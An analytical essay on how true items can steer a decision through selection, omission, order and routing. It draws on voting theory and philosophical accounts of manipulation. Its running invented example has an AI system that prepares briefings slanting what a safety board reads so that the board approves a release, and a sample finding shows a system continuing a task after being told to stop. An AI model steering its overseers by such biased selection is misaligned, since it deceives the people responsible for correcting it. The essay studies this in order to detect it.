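# Why tests of single acts miss manipulation by selection and order

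## How true and relevant items can steer a decision

Agenda setting is choosing what a group will consider and in what order. A committee chair does it by picking the papers for a meeting, an editor by laying out a front page, and software by ranking search results or condensing a hundred reports into a briefing. Political scientists and economists have studied the power this gives the agenda setter for more than half a century, mostly in legislatures and committees.

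Someone who chooses what a group reads, what to leave out and what to put first can push the group towards a decision, even when everything it reads is true, relevant and fairly stated. Most tests for manipulation examine a single statement or act, so they miss cases like this, where each statement and act is acceptable on its own. AI systems now do some of this sorting and summarising, and their readers can include the people who oversee AI.

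An *item* is one report, finding, article or option that can go before a reader or a deciding body. The *agenda setter* is the person, office or system that decides which items a deciding body sees and in what order. The *pool* is every item available to the agenda setter, and the *docket* is what it chose from the pool for one meeting, in the order the body sees it. *Routing* is the practice of selecting, omitting, ordering and directing items across many occasions. An *act-by-act test* judges each statement or act separately, for example by its truth, relevance and fairness. A *pattern test* judges a docket, or a series of dockets, against the pool behind it.

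The argument then runs as follows.

1. A deciding body with limited time reads a docket and never sees most of the pool.
2. On a hard question the pool holds true and relevant items that point in different directions.
3. The agenda setter can therefore fill a docket with nothing but true, relevant and fairly worded items and still choose which way it leans.
4. A body that takes the docket for a fair sample of the pool will move with the lean.
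5. An act-by-act test looks at the items singly. Each one passes, so the docket passes.
6. The lean is a relation between docket and pool, and only a test that looks at both can find it.

Step 4 is the most open to doubt, since a decision-making body may not be so trusting. The other steps are mostly routine, as a numerical example shows.

### An invented docket

Suppose a safety board must judge whether a new AI system is safe to release, and another AI system prepares its dockets. The second system draws on a pool of 40 findings, all true, relevant and fairly worded. Twenty favour release, such as a finding that the new system leaked no customer data in 2,000 simulated conversations. The other twenty weigh against release, such as a finding that the new system continued a task in 3 of 50 trials after an operator told it to stop.

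The board starts out 50% confident that the system is safe, or odds of 1 to 1. The findings are independent, and each favourable one doubles the odds, because such findings are twice as common with safe systems as with unsafe ones. Each unfavourable finding halves the odds. If the board read the whole pool of twenty favourable and twenty unfavourable findings, the doublings and halvings would cancel out and leave it at 50%.

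The board has time for eight findings. The AI system that prepares the docket picks six favourable ones and two unfavourable ones. Six doublings and two halvings come to four net doublings, or odds of 16 to 1, and the board leaves the meeting about 94% sure that the system is safe (16 divided by 17). Other dockets of eight from the same pool would have sent it elsewhere:

| Favourable findings | Unfavourable findings | Odds that the system is safe | Probability |
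|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 0 | 8 | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

Suppose an auditor checks the docket of six favourable and two unfavourable findings. She traces each finding to its source and confirms that it is true, that it shifts the odds by a factor of two, and that its wording matches the original report without slant. She may even approve of the docket for including bad news. If she asks why a particular unfavourable finding is missing, she can be told that the docket had room for only eight findings, so thirty-two had to be left out, and that this one was no weightier than those included. That answer is honest for each of the eighteen missing unfavourable findings, but together the omissions moved the board from 50% to 94%.

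This works even when the pool is unbalanced. If the pool held ten favourable findings and thirty unfavourable ones, a board that read them all would put the odds of safety at about one in a million. The docket of six favourable and two unfavourable findings could still be drawn from that pool, and it would still leave the board 94% confident that the system is safe. Even a docket of four and four, which looks fair, would leave the board at 50% on a system that is almost certainly unsafe. A docket's balance is therefore a poor guide to whether it represents its pool fairly.

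The example depends on several assumptions. The findings are independent, so eight of them provide eight findings' worth of evidence. In practice, two tests of the same weakness overlap, and the later one adds little. The findings are also equally important, so the most common honest reason for omitting one, that others matter more, doesn't apply. The board has no source of information except the docket. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a less passive body, whose members can pay to gather more information after a lobbyist who wants the policy enacted has supplied his. A real safety board could likewise commission its own tests. The model is only partly reassuring, though, because when a single member decides, she gathers nothing herself and votes on what the lobbyist gave her. Most importantly, the board treats the eight findings as representative, as if whoever picked them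 had ignored which decision they supported. A board that suspected otherwise would discount them, though it could not easily tell by how much.

The arithmetic proves that steering is possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone does it or that every lopsided docket involves wrongdoing. Somebody has to leave out thirty-two findings, and a conscientious official could arrive at six and two by chance or from a sincere view of what mattered.

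*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. It simulates a community of scientists choosing between two actions. Action A works half the time and action B somewhat more often, but nobody knows at the start that B is better. In each round the scientists try the action they favour, share results with their neighbours and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policy makers run no trials and start out sceptical of B. They listen to some or all of the scientists and to a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only results that happen to favour A.

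Nobody in the model fakes results, and the scientists publish all of theirs. Under many of the settings that Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers, updating by the same rule, became nearly certain of the falsehood. This follows from step 2 of the argument. When a phenomenon involves chance, honest studies of it produce results on both sides, so the propagandist can always select a biased sample of them. The model inflates the effect because a policy maker who receives the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice.

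A historical case inspired the model. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American cigarette companies had set up, sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised research favourable to the industry but also questioned the research on the other side, so it did not rely on selection alone. The effect can also occur without anyone intending to mislead. In a variant of the model, journalists who try to be "fair" to both positions end up imitating the propagandist, much as the docket of four and four does with the lopsided pool.

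### Four levers

The agenda setter in the example used both selection and omission. Each can occur with little or none of the other, though this is hard to see when only eight of forty findings fit on the docket. Suppose that the board has time for a long docket and receives 36 of the 40 findings, and that the four missing ones all count against release. Twenty doublings and sixteen halvings make the odds 16 to 1, the same result as the docket of six and two. This agenda setter has selected hardly anything and has only withheld four findings, and a board with 36 reports has little reason to think any are missing. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist selects but withholds nothing, since the policy makers still hear from scientists directly. He adds weight to one side of what they already get.

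An agenda setter can also steer a decision by choosing who receives which findings. Suppose the board has three members who decide by majority, and the agenda setter divides the forty findings among them. Two members each get ten favourable findings and six unfavourable ones, with no overlap, and each arrives at odds of 16 to 1 for safety. The third gets the remaining eight, all unfavourable, and arrives at 256 to 1 against. The board votes two to one for release. Each of the forty findings went to a board member, so a check for omissions would find none. The manipulation fails once the members pool their findings. Similarly, in simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policy makers who listened to more of the scientists were harder to deceive.

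The levers can be applied more lightly when they are spread over time. A docket of five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones looks nearly even, and alone it yields odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Three such dockets at successive meetings, each with fresh findings, yield 64 to 1, or above 98%. By then the board has read 24 of the 40 findings and might reasonably think it knows the subject well. Routing needs a word of its own because someone reviewing any one meeting would find a mild tilt at most.

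The remaining lever is order, and it works in two quite different ways, one on readers and one on voters.

### Order when readers stop early

In this example, order does not matter if the board reads all forty findings before deciding, because doublings and halvings multiply to the same product in any sequence. But few people read to the end of a folder once they feel sure. Suppose that the board stops as soon as it reaches 90%, and that the folder contains the whole pool with four favourable findings on top. The first finding takes the board to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, the second to 80%, the third to 89% and the fourth to 94%. The board then stops, leaving thirty-six findings unread, including every unfavourable one. The agenda setter can still truthfully say that the board had access to everything.

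Part of the problem is a careless stopping rule. If someone shuffled the forty findings at random, a board reading from the top would reach 90% at some point in about 46% of shuffles and stop there, even though the full record is evenly split. An agenda setter who controls the order can make this happen every time, and can also choose the direction if the board is equally quick to stop at 10%.

### Order when members vote

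Many bodies choose among options by a series of votes rather than by weighing evidence towards a single probability. According to *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), groups with many alternatives often narrow them first, through committee reports, common consent or a chairman's decision, and then work through the rest by a set procedure. One such procedure is to vote on options two at a time. *No Way Out* (2025) lists legislatures, academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms among the places that use such sequences of votes.

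Give the three-member board three options: A, release to everyone; B, release to vetted organisations only; C, hold the system back for more tests. The first member ranks them A, B, C. The second ranks them B, C, A. The third ranks them C, A, B, perhaps because she wants more tests but thinks that a restricted release would hide faults which open use would expose. A majority prefers A to B (the first and third members), a majority prefers B to C (the first and second), and a majority prefers C to A (the second and third). The group's preferences run in a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. The board votes on two options and then sets the winner against the option still waiting. There are three ways to do it:

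| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |

The option that enters last wins every time, so the chair who sets the order can get any result she likes without a false statement or a loaded question. The economist Duncan Black's rule of thumb was "the later any motion enters the voting, the greater its chance of adoption". Niemi and Gretlein (1985), in *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders*, proved a version of this rule and qualified it. A chair who does not know the group's preferences should put the options to the vote in reverse order of her own preference, with her favourite last. A chair who does know them, and sees that no option beats all the others, should pick a specific sequence, in which her favourite may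 not come last.

In *Sometimes it Gets Complicated*, an MIT lecture that uses the same three rankings, Olken puts the chance of such a cycle at 1 in 18 when three voters rank three options at random. He adds that cycles become almost certain with many options. Real preferences are not random, however. If the options lie along one scale and every member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, some option beats or ties with each of the others and no cycle can arise. The invented board has a cycle only because its third member prefers both extremes to the middle.

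The example also assumes that members vote sincerely, each for the option she prefers in each pair. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature on which an agenda setter is close to a dictator over sincere voters and much weaker against strategic ones, then argues that strategic voting weakens the setter this much only under a narrow type of agenda. Foresight barely helps in the three-option cycle. When A faces B and the winner faces C, members who look ahead know that A would lose to C and that B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and B wins instead of C, the last option. But the same reasoning makes A win in the second sequence and C in the third, so the chair can still get whichever outcome she wants by choosing a different order.

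*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four options. From best to worst, the first voter ranks them z, w, x, y; the second x, y, z, w; and the third y, z, w, x. Option z is in force at the start, and the agenda setter wants w. If the voters consider only the vote in hand, she can get it by proposing y against z, then x against y, then w against x. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and the group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z. If she had to publish a fixed sequence in advance, voters who looked ahead could make her settle for x.

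Ali and colleagues' own contribution is to let the agenda setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. She then gets w again, even when the voters foresee everything. In the first round, they can work out that rejecting y eventually leads to x and that accepting it leads to w. Two of the three prefer w to x, so they accept y. The general result requires enough rounds of voting and, for every option except the agenda setter's favourite, another option that she and a majority both prefer. It also depends on a deadline. Earlier studies that Ali and colleagues cite found that the agenda setter's power shrinks severely when the group can reopen the matter indefinitely.

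Evidence from actual committees is older and more limited. In the 1970s Levine and Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide, at one meeting and by majority vote, which aircraft to keep. Members had strong opinions, a few hundred possible fleets remained after discussion, and the two had a chance to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports the experiments that grew out of this and concludes that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), says the effect was clearly established in experiments that sharply restricted conversation among the members. Whether it holds among people who talk freely was then an open question, which is relevant to a board whose members each read a briefing alone.

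### Riker and the art of arranging choices

The political scientist William Riker called this kind of manoeuvre *heresthetic*, from a Greek word for choosing. Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, told twelve stories of it, including how Lincoln outmanoeuvred Douglas in their debates and how a parliamentary trick defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980. He explained the word as "structuring the world so you can win", as quoted by Noggle (2021) in *Manipulation in Politics*. In a later book, quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, Riker described a "feasible set" of everything people talk about as possible subjects for group decision, a "misty swamp" from which politicians form "the set of considered issues". These two sets are related in nearly the same way as the pool and the docket, but they contain issues rather than findings.

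Riker did not think heresthetic wrong in itself. He tells the story of the flying club, whose chairman arranges the votes to suit his own taste in aeroplanes, and defends the chairman because he "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda". When preferences run in a circle, every voting order favours somebody, and there is no will of the group for the chairman to thwart. Riker asks why the chairman should be expected to act against himself.

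The defence has some force for the voting cycle, but it is weaker for the docket, where the pool supplies a neutral answer of 50%. A docket of four and four would have led the board to that answer, so an agenda setter who sends six and two moves the board away from it. Noggle makes a related point against Riker's relaxed view of gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan gain. He argues that even if no map is uniquely correct, some may be more legitimate than others. He also reports an objection from the political theorist Andrew Sabl, who grants that heresthetic may be innocent in the abstract but observes that in practice its users tend to overwhelm their audience with procedural detail and then offer a slanted interpretation of it. Outsiders seldom have reason to acquire the expertise to see through this.

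Riker's cases also differ from the docket in that his chairman changes nobody's mind. The members' preferences among the aeroplanes stay fixed, and the order of the votes produces the result he likes. The agenda setter who prepares the safety board's docket changes what the members believe and leaves them sincerely convinced. Theorists disagree about whether either practice, or both, counts as manipulation.

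## What theories of manipulation say about items and patterns

Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right. They have now proposed many definitions without agreeing on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts most of them into three rough groups. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or damages a person's reasoning, some as trickery, and some as pressure that falls short of coercion. Pressure has little to do with dockets, because nobody threatens or nags the safety board. The entry does mention that accurate information on food labels or in advertising might manipulate people through the choice of what to include.

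Changing a person's beliefs is different from arranging their situation, and this distinction separates the agenda setter who prepares the safety board's docket from Riker's chairman. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagined a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. The malingerer changed the officer's beliefs but only arranged the psychiatrist's situation. The docket changes the board's beliefs, as the act changed the officer's, although everything in the docket is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Riker's heresthetic with what happened to the psychiatrist, which some theorists would not call manipulation at all. Most of the definitions below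 concern changes to a person's mind, so they don't cover a chair who only orders the votes.

Three test cases show where the definitions differ. The *finding* is a single true, relevant and fairly worded report that the new AI system leaked no customer data in 2,000 simulated conversations. The *docket* is the six favourable and two unfavourable findings that raised the board's confidence from 50% to 94%, though the pool was evenly split. The *year* is a new case, in which the board releases the system and reviews it every month. Each month, fresh tests produce another pool of forty findings, twenty on each side, and the AI system that prepares the dockets sends the board five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones. Each docket multiplies the board's odds that the system is safe by four. After twelve dockets, a board that began at even odds reaches about 17 million to 1, even though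 every pool was evenly split.

A single docket with five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones is very weak evidence of biased selection, because someone who drew eight findings at random from an evenly split pool of forty would get five or more favourable ones about 35% of the time. The chance of that happening in twelve draws in a row is about three in a million.

### Hidden influence

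Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially influential. They mean influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The influence also has to stay hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, reads them as saying that a trick its target sees through is only an attempt at manipulation.

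The finding passes, since the board knows that it is reading a test result and why. The docket is harder to judge. The board knows that someone picked the eight findings from a larger number, but it doesn't know which way the selection leans and couldn't learn this from the docket. The influence is hidden in the required sense if the other thirty-two findings are out of reach, but probably not if they are in an annex that a member could skim in an hour.

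In the year-long case, each docket is less slanted and the slant is harder to notice. A member who kept count would see more favourable than unfavourable findings every month, but she would expect the same from an honest agenda setter reporting on a safe system. She could not use her count to tell the two apart without knowing the pools of findings from which the dockets were drawn.

Klenk argues that the definition is wrong in general, because people can manipulate in plain sight. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, though he hid nothing about his method. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If one board member works out how the agenda setter chooses items and the others don't, the definition oddly implies that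 the agenda setter manipulates them but not her with the same docket, despite treating them all alike.

The political theorist Gregory Whitfield (2020) offers a variant that fits the docket better. He says manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. An agenda setter who can truthfully reply that there was room for only eight findings can very plausibly deny any intent to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nagging or peer pressure needs deniability, but that objection concerns other kinds of manipulation.

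### Reasons and attention

Other definitions concern what the influence does to the target's reasoning, whether or not she notices it. Moti Gorin (2018) describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. For Massimo Renzo (2025), a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. Renzo thinks the manipulator uses the target's rational capacities rather than disabling them. In the docket example, the board reaches 94% by updating correctly on every finding.

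One way to make "tracking" precise is to ask whether the result would have been different if the reasons had been different. The finding passes this test, because if the system had leaked data, the testers would have reported leaks. The docket may fail it, because an agenda setter who wants release can send six favourable findings and two unfavourable ones whether the pool holds twenty unfavourable findings or thirty. To discover this, an observer has to compare dockets with pools, and she can make twelve such comparisons over the year but only one from a single docket.

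The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reason" has many senses (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and others) and that these accounts are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose one. This is less of a problem for a safety board than for most people, because the findings in the pool are the reasons it wants to respond to. The words "deliberately" and "intentionally" are more of an obstacle if the agenda setter is an AI system.

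Trickery accounts focus on the target's resulting state of mind. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and a pattern of attention does if the person focuses too much on something less relevant to her choice.

The ideal for belief does not count the docket as manipulation when the agenda setter happens to be right. If the new system really is safe, the board ends up with a true belief, and the only fault is in how it got there. The ideal for attention does better, because favourable findings make up half of the evidence but three quarters of what the board reads. Those findings are no less relevant than the ones they displace, however, so Noggle's norm needs a small repair to require that attention be in proportion to relevance. A single finding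 cannot violate the repaired norm, since it has nothing to be out of proportion with. The docket does violate it, and so does the year, in which favourable findings take up five eighths of the board's reading every month.

Theorists who treat manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle (1996) asks whether the *influencer* regards the resulting state of mind as faulty, while Jason Hanna (2015) asks whether it is faulty in fact. A conscientious official might send the board six favourable findings and two unfavourable ones because she sincerely thinks the favourable tests were better designed. Noggle's version clears her, because by her own standard she has directed the board's attention well, but Hanna's does not if the tests were equally good. Claudia Mills (1995) says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Here the only bad reason is the unstated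 premise that the eight findings are typical of the forty; none of the findings is itself a bad reason.

Noggle's Mistake Account of 2025 holds that manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces an akratic choice, one made against one's own better judgement. The finding itself induces no mistake, but the docket does if the board takes it for a fair sample. The board can also make a mistake about the agenda setter. Members who check every finding for twelve months and never catch an error will come to trust it. They have good grounds to trust it on the accuracy of each finding, but not on the choice of findings.

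### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk (2021) proposed that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. The manipulator still had to intend the influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) replaces intention with function. An influence is manipulative if it serves a goal and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. One of his examples is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which optimises for a goal. Even if no engineer wants this outcome, the algorithm may offer an extremist video whether or not the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

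On this view even a single finding can be manipulative, depending on how it was chosen for the docket. If an AI system has learned that the data-leak finding wins approvals, and includes it only for that reason, the finding is manipulative even though it is true and relevant. Klenk cites a similar case from Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. An auditor can't tell from the finding alone why it was included, but she has a better chance of telling from the whole docket. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. If the pool is evenly split and its findings are equally weighty, the second method would produce a docket with about four findings from each side. Over the year, the auditor can make this comparison twelve times.

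The 2021 wording has a gap, however, because it mentions only reasons *for* whatever the manipulator wants. An agenda setter may sincerely want the board to understand the case for release, and may pick the six findings that explain it best. She is indifferent only to the reasons against release. The 2024 version helps by referring to reasons in general, but Klenk leaves open what it takes to reveal them. He also admits the opposite danger, that the view could class generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

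Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that anyone will find a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats it as a cluster concept, which applies to a case depending on how closely the case resembles clear examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine links the cluster's features. These include an intention to influence someone in that way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects the target doesn't want, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient.

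The finding has none of the features to any significant degree. The docket has at least three, since the board can't see how the agenda setter selected it, wouldn't want to be at 94% when the evidence is evenly split, and expects a briefing to be representative. The year has the same three, and the board's expectation of fairness grows with each accurate docket. Cohen's view therefore applies to patterns without modification, because a practice can have these features as easily as an act can. However, it draws no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. He also argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad", so a close resemblance wouldn't show that anyone had done wrong.

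### When a sincere speaker withholds a fact

Many agenda setters who tilt a docket believe in the conclusion they are promoting. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines this case. Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks the facts are true but that Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions, which are necessary and jointly sufficient:

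1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. The speaker holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. The speaker knows of some correct information that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission.

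These conditions concern a fact that the listener never sees. Inspecting a finding that the listener does see can't reveal such a fact, so the finding passes. The verdict on the docket depends on why each missing finding was left out. Breakey accepts that nobody has unlimited time, and he doesn't count foregrounding or prioritising the points one finds most telling as rational manipulation. An agenda setter can therefore defend leaving out eighteen unfavourable findings for lack of space, but not leaving out a single one for fear of its effect. Order alone also passes, unless it buries evidence. Breakey does count it as manipulation when a speaker puts evidence only in the fine print to suppress it.

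Breakey argues that in long discussions or repeated communications, the speaker will at some point have an opportunity to bring up the awkward evidence. Over a year, twelve dockets of eight findings have 96 places. If none of them is used for the finding that the system carried on in 3 of 50 trials after an operator told it to stop, lack of space is no longer a believable defence.

Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong because it disrespects the listener's autonomy in three ways. First, the listener wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and he hasn't consented to less. The method works only if he doesn't know about it. Second, the speaker replaces his reasoning with her own. Third, his later choices are less his own as a result. Rational manipulation also has practical risks, because the listener doesn't know the full case for or against his belief.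 The belief may collapse when the missing evidence turns up, and he will have reason to resent the person who hid it.

Whether withholding is permissible depends largely on what the listener expects. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson will dwell on a product's merits. Breakey holds that such cases don't involve rational manipulation. An author who writes for a wide audience has a legitimate reason to skip points that only some readers would care about. Teachers may keep misleading truths from young children, whose autonomy calls for less deference. Breakey also allows that rare emergencies might justify rationally manipulating adults, but he does not extend this to scientists who would conceal how research works because the public might misunderstand it.

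A safety board's expectations may be less clear than a juror's. The board should expect advocacy from the developer's engineers when they present their own product, but it would not expect it from its own secretariat. An AI system that the developer built and the board uses as its secretary could fit either description. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible where the two sides understand the speaker's role differently.

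### Semi-ideal conditions

Four of Breakey's five conditions concern what the speaker wants, believes or fears. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) aims to avoid relying on the speaker's mental states, because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. It starts with the listener, who is in *semi-ideal conditions* with respect to a question or choice if someone has presented her with all the available relevant information and she has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still reason badly. Allowing for this keeps the standard testable, since researchers can put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

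Tarsney defines a statement as *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A true statement can meet either definition. One of his examples of deception without falsehood is a news channel that reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group, an unrepresentative sample of the relevant facts that suggests the group is unusually criminal without ever saying so.

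His formal definition nevertheless applies to "a statement", and it gives wrong results when the statement is one finding. A board in semi-ideal conditions would have read all forty findings and would stand at 50%, where the real board also starts. The data-leak finding moves the real board to 67%, further from the semi-ideal answer, so it counts as deceptive under the definition. An unfavourable finding that came first would also count as deceptive, because it would move the board to 33%. If it came after the data-leak finding, it would return the board to 50% and would not count as deceptive. Whether the same honest report counts as deceptive therefore depends on what the board read just before it.

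The definition gives the expected answer for the docket. Six and two moves the board from 50% to 94% and fails, while four and four leaves it at 50% and passes. Six and two would fail even if the new system were safe, because the standard is what the board would endorse, not what is true. Tarsney chose that standard because, he argues, a definition that measured distance from the truth might permit or even require an AI system to hide inconvenient evidence for people's own good.

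A docket can easily be treated as a statement, since Tarsney explains in a footnote that he means "linguistic output, of whatever length". This holds even though the AI system that prepares the docket wrote none of the findings, because a news channel can likewise mislead its viewers through its run of reports without inventing anything. By the same reasoning, the year can count as one very long statement.

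Two other features of the definition cause problems. First, "available" information means information available to humanity as a whole, such as pages on the public internet. A developer's internal test results are not public, so a board in semi-ideal conditions would not have seen them. When the definition is applied to dockets, the available information has to be the pool instead of the public record.

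The other problem is that the definition measures movement from the listener's starting belief, so it misses an agenda setter who only slows the listener's progress towards the truth. In the earlier example, a board that read the whole pool of ten favourable and thirty unfavourable findings would be almost certain that the system is unsafe. A docket of four favourable and four unfavourable findings leaves the board's confidence that the system is safe at 50%, and because the board hasn't moved, the docket isn't deceptive under the definition. A docket of three and five isn't deceptive either, because it lowers that confidence to 20%, which is closer to the truth. Yet a docket in proportion to the pool would hold two favourable and six unfavourable findings, and would lower it to 6%.

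### Small effects on many people

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, study companies that use AI to analyse people's data and target them with advertisements, recommendations and news. They argue that changing a person's behaviour by undermining her decision-making power, for example by preying on her emotions or cognitive biases, is sufficient for manipulation. Decision-making power is roughly the ability to choose the options that advance one's goals, given one's beliefs. The docket doesn't clearly meet this condition, because it changes the board's beliefs but not the board's ability to act on them. However, Benn and Lazar also think that persuasion can be morally problematic, whatever we call it, if it conceals a fact that would weaken it, as the docket does.

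Benn and Lazar's more distinctive idea is *stochastic manipulation*, in which an intervention has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can still change what a large group does. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They argue that this wrongs each individual only slightly, because an attempt that will probably fail is less disrespectful than one that is sure to succeed.

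Benn and Lazar defend the claim by *reductio*. Suppose someone tries to manipulate a thousand people, with a 1% chance of success on each, and sways ten. Suppose also that each of the ten has as strong a complaint as someone manipulated with near certainty. Benn and Lazar hold that when success depends on luck, a failed attempt can't be very much less wrong than a successful one. The other 990 people, whose behaviour never changed, would then each have nearly as strong a complaint as the person manipulated with near certainty. That is implausible, so the complaints of the ten must be weaker than they first seemed. Benn and Lazar think the main wrong is the power that a few people gain over whole populations. The suspicion that others are under remote control also makes it harder for citizens to deliberate together in good faith.

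Benn and Lazar add up small effects over many people. In the docket, small effects add up over many findings, and in a committee they can add up over both. Suppose a committee of eleven decides by majority, and each member starts with a 50% chance of voting for release. The agenda setter then makes five slightly slanted choices of findings, each of which raises every member's chance by one percentage point, to 55% in total. If the members vote independently, the chance of a majority for release rises from 50% to 63%, and in an assembly of 101 it rises to 84%, even though the five choices together have only a one in twenty chance of changing any given member's vote.

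These figures overstate the effect if the parts are not independent. Benn and Lazar point out that repeated exposures to one advertisement are not like repeated rolls of a die, and five findings on the same theme may have only the effect of two. Committee members who share doubts tend to vote together, which reduces the committee's 13-point shift towards the 5 points of a single member.

The claim that individuals suffer little wrong is less convincing for a committee than for an electorate. Benn and Lazar base it partly on the fact that one vote almost never decides an election, so the voter has little at stake. In a committee of eleven undecided members, each member's vote is decisive about a quarter of the time, because the other ten split five to five that often. She may also have to answer for the decision. And a docket that takes every member from 50% to 94% doesn't rely on luck, so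 its author can't claim that the wrong is smaller because the attempt would probably fail.

### Some order is unavoidable

An agenda setter with room for eight findings has to leave out the rest and put one of the eight first. Defenders of *nudges*, subtle and non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices, make a similar point. A doctor can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and if she gives both figures, she must give one of them first. They ask how it could be manipulative for her to choose the frame deliberately when she can't avoid framing the decision one way or another.

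The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the limit of eight means that most findings must be left out, but it doesn't require favourable findings to outnumber unfavourable ones by three to one.

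The reply requires that Jones could have done something else, and he could have stood still. The agenda setter also has alternatives, since it can draw findings at random or choose them by a rule that ignores which side they help. Riker said that his flying-club chairman had no neutral agenda available. That is true of any fixed order of votes in a cycle, but the chairman could have drawn lots for the order.

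The analogy also relies on Jones's purpose. If the crowd had carried his rival out of the door, the rival would have been unlucky, but nobody would have wronged him. The analogy therefore can't settle the case of an agenda setter that has no purposes.

### Bias without intention

Gorin, Renzo and many others define manipulation as requiring an intention. If they are right, an AI system without intentions can't manipulate anybody. Its lopsided dockets would be biased, like the readings of a scale that shows everyone two kilos too heavy, and the remedy would be to recalibrate the system.

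It is doubtful that even people must intend to manipulate in order to do so. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan manipulates them although she doesn't consciously intend to. Defenders of the intent requirement can deny that Joan is manipulative.

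The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. The entry lists several possible responses. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or deny that the algorithm manipulates, though many people will dislike both options. We could also say that it manipulates in a looser sense, follow Klenk in asking whether its influence reflects any concern with how that influence works, or blame a designer who took too little care.

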